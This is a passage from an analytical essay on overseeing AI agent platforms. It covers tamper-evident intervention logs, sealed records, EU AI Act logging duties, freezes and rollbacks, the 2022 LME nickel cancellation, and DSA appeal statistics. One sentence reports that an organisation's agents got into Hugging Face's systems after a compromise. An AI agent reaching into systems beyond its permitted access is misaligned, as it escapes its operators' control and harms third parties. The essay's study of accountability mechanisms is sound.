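Certificate Transparency has used logs like these for years to protect websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's site to someone else, that person can impersonate the bank. Public logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested.

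A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Laurie and colleagues explain that if browsers refuse certificates without receipts, authorities have to log everything they issue. Chrome began requiring these receipts for new certificates in 2018. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same method to AI agents' actions, the system now protects billions of certificates.

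The logs help only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service Cloudflare runs. Cloudflare learned of the certificates only from outsiders. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

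Cloudflare, an internet security company that runs Certificate Transparency logs, missed log entries about itself for 18 months. "We failed three times", it admitted, as quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alerts missed certificates for numerical addresses, and even if the alerts had worked, its filters weren't good enough to pick out the important ones. The owner of one shopping agent will very likely miss entries too, so an agent platform should send owners the entries about their agents instead of expecting them to search.

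A signed timestamp is also only a promise to add an entry to the log. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that users of newer transparency logs instead check an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log. An agent platform built from scratch has little reason to rely on signed timestamps alone.

### Why a perfect log can be incomplete

Zhao proves that a log kept by the party under audit can never show that it is complete. Suppose an operator freezes agents A and B with valid approvals and logs both freezes. Now suppose it also freezes agent C without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can't safely conclude that every freeze had approval. Signatures and witnesses don't help, because they cover only the entries the operator submitted.

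The operator's claim is much easier to disprove than to support. If an outside record shows the freeze on C, and a complete register of approvals has no approval for that freeze, the claim is false. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have revealed any unapproved freeze. Zhao calls the claim "undecidable" when the evidence neither disproves nor supports it, and wants auditors to name the missing record. For instance, if the operator has lost an hour of approvals, the auditor should report the loss but can't infer that the freezes in that hour lacked approval.

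Zhao also cites a preprint that tested this. Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Checking that log's hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. The test is small, but the result is what the proof predicts, since a false entry gets a valid hash just as a true one does.

Some papers on agent logs state this limit more openly than others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That may be true of the entries in Mandato's chain, since removing one would break the chain, but the chain wouldn't show an action that never passed through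 Mandato.

### No receipt, no override

A platform can borrow the browsers' rule and refuse to carry out any override without a receipt:

1. The reviewers sign a record of the exact action they want.
2. The log adds the record, and a quorum of witnesses signs the new root.
3. The gateway, the software that controls agents' accounts, checks the inclusion proof, the signatures and whether the action matches the record.
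4. The gateway carries out the action and logs the result.

A receipt check at the gateway would stop an employee with a grudge from using it to freeze an agent secretly, but it can't prevent concealed interventions that bypass the gateway. Certificate authorities mostly can't switch off the check in a browser, because other companies make the browsers, whereas a platform operator usually controls both its gateway and the database behind it. At Moltbook, anyone with the database key could rewrite a post directly, so a receipt check at the gateway would not have prevented this.

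An operator can limit its own ability to bypass the gateway. An outside company could hold one of two keys needed to change a customer's balance. Owners' agents could also sign their messages, so that a recipient would notice if the operator changed a word. Neither measure would reveal that the operator had delayed a message or moved a seller down the search results.

Waiting for a receipt could also be dangerous during an attack, especially if the log is down. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a faster local receipt, which confirms that a stored decision can be recovered after a crash but has no outside witnesses. A platform might accept a local receipt for an emergency freeze but require a witnessed one within ten minutes, and lift the freeze automatically if none arrives. An attacker who could block the witnesses could then free the frozen agent, so a larger group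 of reviewers should be able to extend the freeze.

The ten-minute limit matters because an operator can rewrite its own log until an outsider has a copy of the root. *Agent Flight Recorder* copies its checkpoints to a blockchain in the background to avoid slowing the agent. This is reasonable for ordinary events, but it also gives the operator time to rewrite the log before a checkpoint is copied.

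### Comparing the log with owners' records

An auditor can find unlogged interventions by comparing the operator's log with what owners and their agents recorded. Each logged freeze should match an interruption in the owner's record, and any interruption the owner can't explain should match a log entry or have another cause.

Two records can disagree even when nobody has concealed anything. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log shows three emails, but the company's mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. On a platform, a missed order might result from a secret freeze or a broken connection, so the auditor would need a third record, such as the network provider's, to tell which.

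Random checks work well when concealment is fairly common. If 1 percent of interventions are unlogged, 300 random checks give an auditor about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The number of checks needed for that chance is about three divided by the unlogged share, so a share of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 checks.

The auditor can't draw this sample from the log, because concealed interventions aren't in it. Suppose she samples interruptions from owners' records instead, and 5 percent of them were interventions. If 1 percent of those interventions are unlogged, 0.05 percent of the interruptions are concealed interventions, and she needs about 6,000 checks. If she fails to recognise half of the concealed interventions she examines, she needs twice as many checks.

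Random checks are likely to miss a targeted attack. If an operator secretly slows three of its 10,000 sellers, a random sample of 300 sellers has a 9 percent chance of including any of the three. The auditor would do better to start with sellers who have complained or who compete with the operator.

### Sealed records

An operator can log a secret investigation without revealing it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for doing this, designed for American surveillance orders. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Courts often seal the orders behind such requests so that suspects don't find out, then forget to unseal them. Federal judge Stephen Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order, and Frankle and colleagues developed a cryptographic version.

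The log relies on a commitment, which fixes a record's contents without revealing them. The operator can make one by appending a long random number to the record and publishing a hash of the result. When the secrecy ends, the operator publishes the record and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the record is the original, since a different record would give a different hash. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the record during the secrecy period by hashing likely entries, such as "freeze agent 1" and "freeze agent 2", until one matched.

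In the design by Frankle and colleagues, a judge publishes a commitment to each order and the date its seal expires, so the public can see when a court has forgotten to open a record. When the police send a data request to a company, they publish a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge argument, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it can show that the request names the same email address as the judge's order without revealing the address. Goldwasser and Park had earlier proposed similar tools in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* for cases where the law itself is secret.

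Courts can also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Suppose one judge issued seven orders and another issued four. Each splits her number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one to each of three servers:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 52 | −81 | 36 | 7 |
| Second judge | −20 | 60 | −36 | 4 |
| Server's total | 32 | −21 | 0 | 11 |

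The servers publish only their totals, which add up to 11. The full design has 12 servers, one for each regional appeals court, and a judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one server is secure. Frankle and colleagues tested the cryptography and found it fast enough for the whole federal judiciary, about 900 judges. Rival agent platforms could use the same method to publish the combined number of hidden freezes they had made.

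Frankle and colleagues admit that no technology can force people to log what really happened. If the police send a company a request that differs from their commitment, the company can report them. If the police and the company collude, they can leave the request out of the log, and the best remaining check is a judge who asks for the log entries when the data appears as evidence in court.

The risk is greater on an agent platform, where the operator often both orders and carries out an intervention. The reviewer who approves the secrecy should therefore publish a commitment too, so that the operator can't later deny that the case existed. The reviewer should also keep a copy of the random number, or the operator could refuse to open the record. Neither step helps if the operator never tells the reviewer about the case.

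Even a sealed entry can alert a suspect. Frankle and colleagues note that in a quiet area, a criminal group might change its behaviour just because a local judge had approved some surveillance. A small platform has the same problem. To avoid it, the platform could publish ten sealed entries every day, most of them empty, and later open them all to prove that the empty ones contained nothing.

Some recent agent logs can also record commitments to details and reveal the details later. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries and can disclose one event without the rest. *Mandato* can replace sensitive details, such as a customer's name, with commitments.

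### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For remote face recognition and similar systems, the minimum is more specific:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database the system searched;
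- the input that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the matching duty for businesses that use the systems. These duties take effect at the same time as the other postponed rules for high-risk systems.

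None of the three articles requires a tamper-evident log. They also cover what an AI system does, but little of what a platform does to it. Like the oversight duties, they apply to an agent's developer and the business that uses it, so a job marketplace that secretly slows a recruiter's agent would normally have no duty to record the slowdown.

A six-month retention period for logs may also be too short to reveal a hidden intervention. If an operator keeps a freeze secret for seven months, the recruiter may already have deleted the logs that would show its effects. A platform should keep its own record until the owner has been notified and the time to appeal has passed.

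IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that many companies offer an organisational chart as evidence that they meet the Act's duty to assign human overseers. It would rather see companies name a reviewer, specify which decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention and where to escalate a problem, and record what happened. Most of this information would fit in the intervention record above.

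Technical standards may provide more detail. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging has reached its final draft and that a European one is awaiting approval. Zhao proposes that standards require a "second writer", such as a separate gateway, for every type of action with serious consequences.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

A log of interventions takes up little space. A thousand records a day, at one kilobyte each, take one megabyte. Logging the agents' own actions takes far more. If 1,000 agents each take 20 actions a minute, they produce 28.8 million records a day, or about 5 terabytes in six months at one kilobyte per record. Proofs stay small even then. *Right to History* cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed three kilobytes of proof.

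Privacy is harder, because data protection law may require an operator to delete a record that the log is designed to preserve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives operators two options: delete the old records but keep the hashes and proofs, or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log. The first is better for interventions. An operator could store the seller's name and messages outside the tree, put only a commitment to them in it, and later delete both the data and the random number used to make the commitment. The proofs would still work, and outsiders could no longer test guesses about what the record contained.

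A second writer makes the privacy problem worse, since another organisation holds data about the same people. Zhao recommends that this organisation keep only the fields an auditor needs, and only for a limited time. For example, detecting a secret payment block might require the agent's identifier and the time and result of each payment, but not what the customer bought.

Trade secrets are easier to protect because witnesses see only the root and the number of entries. An operator can also commit to each field of a record separately. It could then make the kind of partial disclosure that the Amsterdam court required of X and prove that the details come from the original entry, without revealing its fraud trigger. Competitors may still be able to infer how much fraud a platform has from the number of entries, but the operator can add empty entries to disguise this.

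## Can an override be undone?

A good log tells an operator what an agent's account looked like before an override, but putting the account back that way may not repair the harm. Suppose a ticket marketplace freezes a seller's agent on Thursday over suspected stolen cards and takes down its listings. On Sunday the operator finds that the suspicion was wrong. It can then do three different things, all of which people call reversal:

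- It can lift the freeze, so that the agent may sell again from Sunday onwards.
- It can restore the earlier state, bringing back Thursday's listings, ratings and pending sales.
- It can compensate the seller for losses that neither of these steps repairs.

If the tickets were for a concert that has already taken place, lifting the freeze and restoring the listings only lets the agent advertise and sell tickets that nobody can use, so only financial compensation helps. If the concert is next summer, those two steps may be almost enough.

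### Snapshots and refunds

To restore an agent to an earlier state, an operator needs a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the agent's balance, permissions, messages and unfinished jobs at one moment. Rolling back replaces the current state with the snapshot and discards everything since. If the operator saves a snapshot every hour, a rollback can discard up to an hour of good work along with the bad, or more if nobody knows when the trouble started.

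A rollback also restores only what the snapshot covers. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the vending-machine agent at the Wall Street Journal's offices once ordered live fish. Restoring the previous day's memory would have erased the agent's record of the order without cancelling the order itself.

Other agents make rollback harder, because they may already have relied on the actions it removes. Suppose a shop's agent orders product photos just after the operator saves a snapshot at noon:

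| Time | Event | Shop | Studio | Photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Operator saves a snapshot | £500 | £0 | £0 |
| 12:10 | Shop pays studio £500 | £0 | £500 | £0 |
| 12:20 | Studio pays photographer £300 | £0 | £200 | £300 |
| 12:30 | Photographer pays a camera company outside the platform £200 | £0 | £200 | £100 |

At 12:40 the operator learns that an intruder placed the order, and it rolls the shop's agent back to noon. The accounts now total £800, but the platform holds only £300. The operator can also roll back the studio and the photographer, in what database engineers call a cascading rollback. The accounts then total £500, which is still £200 too much, because the camera company has kept its money. Either the operator or somebody who did nothing wrong has to bear that loss.

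The usual alternative is a compensating transaction, a new action that counteracts an old one without erasing it. A refund is the simplest example. The log keeps both the payment and the refund, so nobody has to delete an entry from a tamper-evident log. The operator can also treat each link differently. It might recover the studio's remaining £200, let the photographer keep her fee because she did the work, and pay the shop the other £300 itself.

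The operator has to decide in advance how to counteract each kind of action. Cancelling a hotel booking may incur a fee. Sending a correction only partly counteracts an email, since the recipient has already read the original. A refund fails if the payee has spent the money.

Holding payments for a day would make refunds more reliable, but the delays add up. The studio would wait a day for the shop's money before paying the photographer, who would wait another day before paying for the camera. An operator might therefore hold only large or unusual payments.

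### The cancelled nickel trades

On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange, the world's main market for industrial metals, cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades agreed that morning. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) sets out what happened.

Several companies, including Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial user of nickel, had large short positions in the metal, so they would lose money if the price rose. Prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, and companies with short positions rushed to buy nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher still. On 7 March nickel for delivery in three months rose 69 percent, nearly five times the next biggest one-day move in 20 years, and closed at $48,078 a tonne. At 06:08 the next morning it reached $101,365.

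The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 05:30. He could find no economic or political news to explain the rise, and by about 05:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly. The LME suspended nickel trading at 08:15.

After suspending trading, the exchange still had to decide what to do about the morning's trades. Its clearing house, LME Clear, stands between every buyer and seller and bears the risk that either will default. To cover this risk, it collects deposits, called margin, whose size depends on the price. At about $80,000 a tonne, members would have owed another $19.75 billion by 09:00. Executives expected at least five members to default, and Chamberlain thought four others were at risk.

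At 09:00 Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met online for 52 minutes. They discussed four options:

| Option | Executives' view |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on their prices | Several members could default. LME Clear would then have to buy nickel to close their positions, pushing the price up and causing more defaults |
| Keep the trades but base margin on the 7 March close | Members would owe only $570 million more, but LME Clear would lack cover for trades at up to $100,000 |
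| Keep the trades but change their prices | The parties might never have agreed to the new prices |
| Cancel the trades | Chosen |

(The High Court's judgment gives $750 million for the second option.)

Nobody who spoke at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly. Chamberlain therefore went back to what he considered the last known good state, the close on 7 March, and cancelled every trade since midnight. This was much like rolling back to the latest snapshot, and it probably removed some orderly trades too.

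The LME announced the cancellation at 12:05 and told members it would send them details of the reversing trades to enter. Its rules bound both sides of every trade on the exchange, so it could reverse both, but it could not reverse deals made elsewhere. A trader who had sold a tonne on the LME at $90,000 and bought one elsewhere at $88,000 would have lost the sale but kept the purchase. If the price had then returned to the 7 March close, the trader's $2,000 profit would have become a loss of about $40,000.

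### What the courts and the regulator decided

The hedge fund Elliott put its lost profits at about $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street put its own at about $15 million, according to the High Court's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street's argument that market participants need confidence in trades they enter in good faith. The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Only Elliott appealed, and it lost in October 2024.

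The LME had relied on regulation 22.1 of its trading rules, which let it cancel, vary or correct any trade when it considered this appropriate. Both sides accepted that the underlying legislation limited this power to exceptional cases. Elliott argued that the LME also needed a published policy on when it would cancel trades. The Court of Appeal said that exceptional circumstances are hard to define in advance. It also held that the EU-derived requirement for a published cancellation policy covers malfunctions on platforms that allow algorithmic trading, and Elliott had made its trades elsewhere. This distinction would help the owner of a trading agent, because the agent's trades are algorithmic. An agent platform that followed the same standard would have to publish its procedure for cancelling trades after a malfunction, including how owners can dispute the result.

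The LME did not consult the traders who stood to lose from the cancellation. Members worried about margin had contacted Chamberlain that morning, and at least one had urged him to cancel. The High Court gave the LME wide discretion over whom to consult. The Court of Appeal rejected that standard because a court must decide for itself whether a procedure was fair, but it still found no unfairness. An open online meeting would have taken much of the day, and traders might not have discussed their positions in front of rivals. The suspension notice had warned that the LME might reverse the morning's trades, and Elliott could not identify anything it would have said that could have changed the decision.

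Elliott failed to name a better argument, which is good evidence that the LME would have cancelled its trades even after a hearing. But the notice was a poor substitute for a hearing, because it invited questions only from members, and Elliott was not a member. The executives' meeting ended shortly before 10:00, more than two hours before the LME announced the cancellation. In that time, the LME could have asked traders for brief private submissions, without making them reveal their positions to each other.

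Elliott also complained that Chamberlain had not investigated the cause of the price rise. Chamberlain didn't know that at 04:49 LME staff had switched off the exchange's price bands, which automatically reject trades outside a set range. The Court of Appeal held that knowing this could not sensibly have changed his view that the market was disorderly and needed urgent action.

The FCA later fined the LME £9,245,900 over the price bands, reduced from £13,208,400 because the LME settled. The *Final Notice* (2025) explains that relatively junior staff in Hong Kong, the only people on duty overnight, switched off the bands so that traders could make genuine trades at the rising price. The LME had not trained them to recognise that genuine trades can also make a market disorderly. The price then rose from $60,000 to more than $100,000 in 79 minutes, faster than the bands would have allowed as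 originally designed. Senior managers learned that the bands had been switched off only on about 9 March, after they had cancelled the trades. The LME took more than two months to tell the FCA, and it had no reliable record of the band settings.

The fine was the FCA's first enforcement action against a British investment exchange. It penalised weak controls up to 08:15 on 8 March, so it was not a finding that the LME should have let the trades stand. The FCA attributed most of the volatility to large positions held outside the exchange. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) quotes the LME's reply that the FCA had not found that the price bands could have prevented the disorder. The LME has since limited daily price moves to 15 percent from the previous close.

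Even so, the LME cancelled other people's trades without knowing that its own staff had made the price rise faster. An overseer that cancels first and investigates later may discover its own mistake only after it has a decision to defend. The LME group also had money at stake, because LME Clear would have faced the defaults. Elliott argued that protecting members or the LME itself was an improper purpose, but the Court of Appeal found that the LME had acted for the whole market.

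Compensation was also hard to get. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) notes that the LME has statutory immunity from damages for its regulatory work, except in human rights claims. Elliott therefore claimed that the LME had interfered with its possessions. The Court of Appeal was willing to treat the agreed trades as possessions, but held that Elliott's rights had always been subject to lawful cancellation.

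A platform might use the same reasoning to defend a cancellation clause in its terms. The clause would be easier to defend against professional traders than against consumers, whom the law protects from unfair terms. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* also quotes the judge calling the price move "a once in a generation event". An operator that cancelled trades every month would struggle to claim that it was responding to events that rare.

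### How long may a freeze last?

A freeze is easier to undo than a cancellation, but a mistaken one costs the owner more every hour. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a freeze will prevent a £1 million theft. Otherwise it is a mistake that costs an innocent owner £5,000 an hour. The expected benefit is 0.1 × £1,000,000 = £100,000. The expected cost after t hours is 0.9 × £5,000 × t = £4,500t. The benefit exceeds the cost as long as:

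t < 100,000 ÷ 4,500, or about 22 hours

The 22-hour limit assumes that a justified freeze prevents the whole theft and costs nobody anything, and that a pound lost by an innocent owner matters as much as a pound stolen. It also assumes that the owner's losses grow steadily, which they often don't. If the owner would lose a £50,000 contract by missing a deadline at hour 12, the limit falls to about 12 hours.

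New evidence changes the limit in a simple way. The initial odds that the suspicion is right are 1 to 9. Evidence that is four times as likely if the agent is guilty multiplies those odds by four, and multiplies the limit by four as well. Evidence that is four times as likely if the agent is innocent divides both by four:

| Evidence | Chance that the suspicion is right | Longest worthwhile freeze |
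|---|---|---|
| Initial suspicion only | 10% | 22 hours |
| A second customer reports a similar theft (four times as likely if guilty) | 31% | 89 hours |
| The owner supplies matching sales records (four times as likely if innocent) | 2.7% | 5.6 hours |

If the owner's records arrive in the seventh hour, the operator should lift the freeze at once.

The operator should set the limit in advance and apply it to the total time frozen. Otherwise, if nobody has learned anything new by hour 22 and the theft is still possible, the same calculation seems to justify another 22 hours, because ending the freeze wouldn't recover what the owner has already lost. The operator could keep renewing the freeze this way forever, and after ten periods an innocent owner would have lost £1.1 million, more than the theft would have taken.

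A freeze only delays a theft unless the operator removes the danger before the freeze ends, for example by replacing a stolen password.

### Should restoring be harder than restricting?

Han and Boyle, who modelled how a supervisor can keep control as agents learn, argue that stopping an activity needs less evidence than restarting it. They propose, as "a default for debate", that restrictions authorised in advance for a specified risk should take effect at once, with a review afterwards. Restoring the activity would need new evidence and independent approval.

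A platform can restart work without restoring the old state. When Han and Boyle's imagined delivery company reopens a closed region, it can reuse trusted routes, reject approvals from before the closure, and give the work to a dispatcher with new limits. They count the restart as successful if deliveries resume, the remaining risk is acceptable, and the supervisor can still close the region again.

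OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports requiring a separate check before restarting. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding a serious compromise, and four days later its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. An independent reviewer might have asked what had changed in those two days. The LME was more cautious about reopening its nickel market, waiting until 16 March, when measures were in place to ensure that Tsingshan's banks would support the company. But Chamberlain again made the decision himself.

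The same rule can keep an innocent owner's agent frozen. Suppose the operator freezes an agent on a 10 percent suspicion but won't restore it until the suspicion falls to 1 percent. The owner must find evidence that is 11 times as likely if the agent is innocent as if it is guilty, and may have none. If this adds three days to each freeze, and each owner loses £5,000 an hour, then in 100 such cases the 90 innocent owners lose an extra £32.4 million (90 × 72 × £5,000). The ten justified freezes prevent thefts of at most £10 million.

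Requiring an independent body to approve lifting a freeze can shorten or lengthen a mistaken one. The reviewers who imposed the freeze may not want to admit an error, and an independent body has less reason to defend the decision. But that body may expect to be blamed for releasing a thief and not for keeping an innocent agent frozen another week.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a delay in lifting a restriction as harmless. A delay is nearly harmless under the restriction Han and Boyle have in mind, which closes one region while other deliveries continue, but it does harm when an operator has frozen an owner's whole business. The operator should then need stronger evidence to continue the freeze than it needed to start it, and should lift the freeze if it can't find that evidence.

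After a confirmed attack, the burden can reasonably shift to whoever wants to restart the agent. The original reviewers should also be able to lift a freeze immediately if they find a plain mistake, such as a wrong account number, as long as they log the correction.

### Expiry, fast review and compensation

Automatic expiry, fast review and compensation protect innocent owners in different ways. Take 100 freezes, ten of them justified, with the same figures as before. Suppose a full investigation finds the truth in every case after 22 hours, and any thief the operator releases before then steals £1 million. A quick review after six hours is right about 90% of guilty agents and 90% of innocent ones, and any agent still frozen after it waits for the full investigation.

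| Rule | Innocent owners lose | Theft victims lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | £0 | £10m | £10m |
| Freeze until the full investigation | £9.9m | £0 | £9.9m |
| Automatic expiry after six hours | £2.7m | £10m | £12.7m |
| Quick review after six hours | £3.4m | £1m | £4.4m |

Automatic expiry does worst here because the thieves can wait it out. It would do much better if the danger passed within six hours, for example because the operator had cancelled the stolen cards. A platform can also combine quick review with automatic expiry, so that a freeze ends if nobody reviews it.

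Fast review has the lowest total, but the figures leave out the reviewers' pay. Review saves about £5.5 million over 100 freezes, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than about £55,000 per freeze. The saving also depends on accuracy, because a reviewer who is right only half the time would bring the total to about £11.3 million, which is worse than not freezing anyone.

Compensation by itself shifts the loss from innocent owners to the operator without reducing the total. For a 22-hour freeze, the operator would pay them £9.9 million. This gives the operator a reason to fund fast review, since quicker decisions save it money. It also gives the operator a reason not to admit mistakes, so a separate body should decide the claims.

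A dishonest owner could provoke a freeze and then exaggerate the agent's missed sales when claiming compensation. The operator could pay a fixed sum for each hour of the freeze, based on the agent's recent earnings, and pay more only if the owner proves a larger loss. The operator should pay for honest mistakes as well as negligent ones, because the owner loses just as much from either.

### Does reversibility make overseers too ready to act?

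An overseer who can restore an account with one click may start to assume that freezing it costs nothing. With the same figures, mistakenly freezing an agent for a day costs its owner £120,000, so a freeze is worthwhile only if the suspicion is more than about 11 percent likely to be right. A reviewer who counts only the £10,000 cost of restoring the account would freeze on a suspicion that is 1 percent likely to be right, and about 99 of every 100 owners whose agents were frozen at that level would be innocent.

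A reversible step can also lead quickly to one that is hard to reverse. The LME could lift its suspension of nickel trading at any time, and neither Elliott nor Jane Street challenged the decision to suspend. But because of the suspension, traders and LME Clear needed to know whether the morning's trades would stand, while other metals kept trading. The LME cancelled the nickel trades less than four hours after the suspension began. Before freezing an agent, an operator should check which payments and contracts will fall due during the freeze, and decide what will happen to them.

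Overseers can also be too slow to use a reversible power. According to the FCA, LME managers considered capping the nickel price or suspending trading on 7 March but decided to wait. If they had kept the nickel market closed the next morning, there would have been no trades to cancel. A suspension might have looked like a mistake at the time, because the managers still believed that events in Ukraine explained the price, but it would have been far easier to reverse than the cancellation of $12 billion of trades.

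The nickel case therefore supports acting early with a short halt, as long as the overseer counts the losses the halt causes other people. On the approval form, a platform can have reviewers estimate the owner's loss per hour and multiply it by the length of the freeze. It can also check whether its staff freeze more innocent agents after it makes restoring them easier.

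## Who checks the overseers?

An operator can publish sensible limits on its power to freeze agents and then ignore them. Suppose the ticket marketplace freezes a seller's agent for two weeks under a rule that allows one day. The seller can complain to the marketplace, appeal to an independent body or sue. An auditor might also discover the freeze, and whoever gave the reviewers their power might revoke that power.

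| Check | Who can start it | Evidence it needs | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | The affected owner | Notice of the freeze and the owner's records | Whatever the operator agrees to, including an end to the freeze |
| Independent appeal | Usually the owner | The operator's file on the case | A recommendation, or a reversal if a law or contract makes the result binding |
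| Court review | Someone the decision harmed | Signs of a breach of law or contract; the court can demand more | Cancellation of the decision, or an injunction |
| Outside audit | The operator, a regulator, or a law that sets a schedule | Wide access to logs, staff and systems | Usually nothing; the auditor reports and others act |
| Liability | The person who lost money, or a public enforcer | Proof of a wrong and usually of the loss it caused | Damages or a fine |
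| Loss of the power | Voters, a legislature or whoever else granted it | A record of misuse, or none if the power expires by itself | Removal of the power or the people who hold it |

The first three checks and most liability claims depend on an owner who knows about the intervention to start them, so a hidden freeze can disable them all. An audit or an employee's report can begin without the owner.

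### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes platforms give reasons for restrictions, also gives users two ways to appeal. One is to complain to the platform itself, which under Article 20 must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain about removed posts, lower visibility, suspended accounts and blocked earnings. People who reported something can complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's review and can't leave it entirely to software.

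Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user chooses the body and normally pays little or nothing, while the platform covers the body's fees. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies in eight countries. Platforms must deal with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

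Both articles exempt most platforms run by companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million. A start-up that runs a forum for agents might therefore not have to offer its users either kind of appeal.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains how the centre, one of the certified bodies, handles a case. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, then checks whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

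Two sources give totals across many platforms. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers the period since the Act first applied. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures in the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025.

| Type of appeal | Period | Cases | Went against the platform | Source |
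|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | First two years | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Internal complaint | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% | Maynard |
| Independent body | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Independent body | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% | Maynard |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |

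The 85.5 percent figure probably includes many default decisions, in which nobody examined the content, so it partly measures how often platforms fail to send a file. Of the 10,285 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made in its reporting year, 7,378 were defaults. Platforms lost 88 percent of its cases if the defaults count and 59 percent if they don't.

Winning by default may do little for a user whose account stays closed. Suspended accounts are the closest match to a frozen agent. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms supplied enough content for it to review fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about 35 percent of the cases it reviewed. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of its more than 4,600 eligible account disputes.

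Platforms' compliance varies just as much. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the body's view in nearly 90 percent of cases, and Meta's in about 13 percent. Eder and colleagues work for User Rights and for Tremau, a moderation software company, so both employers gain if platforms take the system more seriously. Still, Appeals Centre Europe has a similar complaint. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

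Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. An innocent owner who loses £5,000 an hour, as in the earlier freeze example, would lose £7.8 million in that time. An agent platform could send the case file to the appeal body as soon as a freeze starts, and agree in advance that the freeze ends if the file doesn't arrive within a day. This would give the operator a reason to send the file.

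Agents could also overwhelm an appeal system, because each agent can file thousands of complaints with almost no effort. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in half a year. Some limit is necessary, but any limit lets operators decide who may complain about them, so an outside body should be able to review such suspensions.

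### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Maynard calls the share of internal complaints that platforms reverse the Act's closest thing to "a self-graded error rate". But people don't appeal at random. Let e be the share of all interventions that are mistaken, a the share of mistaken ones that owners appeal, and b the share of correct ones that owners appeal. If the appeal body always gets the answer right, the overturn rate is:

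e × a ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

With invented numbers, a platform that openly freezes agents can look worse than one that quietly slows them down:

| | Open freezes | Quiet slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Mistaken | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Mistaken and appealed | 2,000 (40%) | 500 (1%) |
| Correct and appealed | 1,900 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 33% |
| Error rate | 5% | 50% |

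The second platform makes ten times as many mistakes, yet its overturn rate is lower because few innocent owners notice what happened to them.

A platform may reverse a decision that was correct when it was made. For example, it may rightly remove a listing that lacks a safety certificate, then restore it once the seller supplies one. This could be one reason why the shopping site SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5 percent of the complaints it ruled on and YouTube in only 9.6 percent. The figures therefore can't show which company makes more mistakes.

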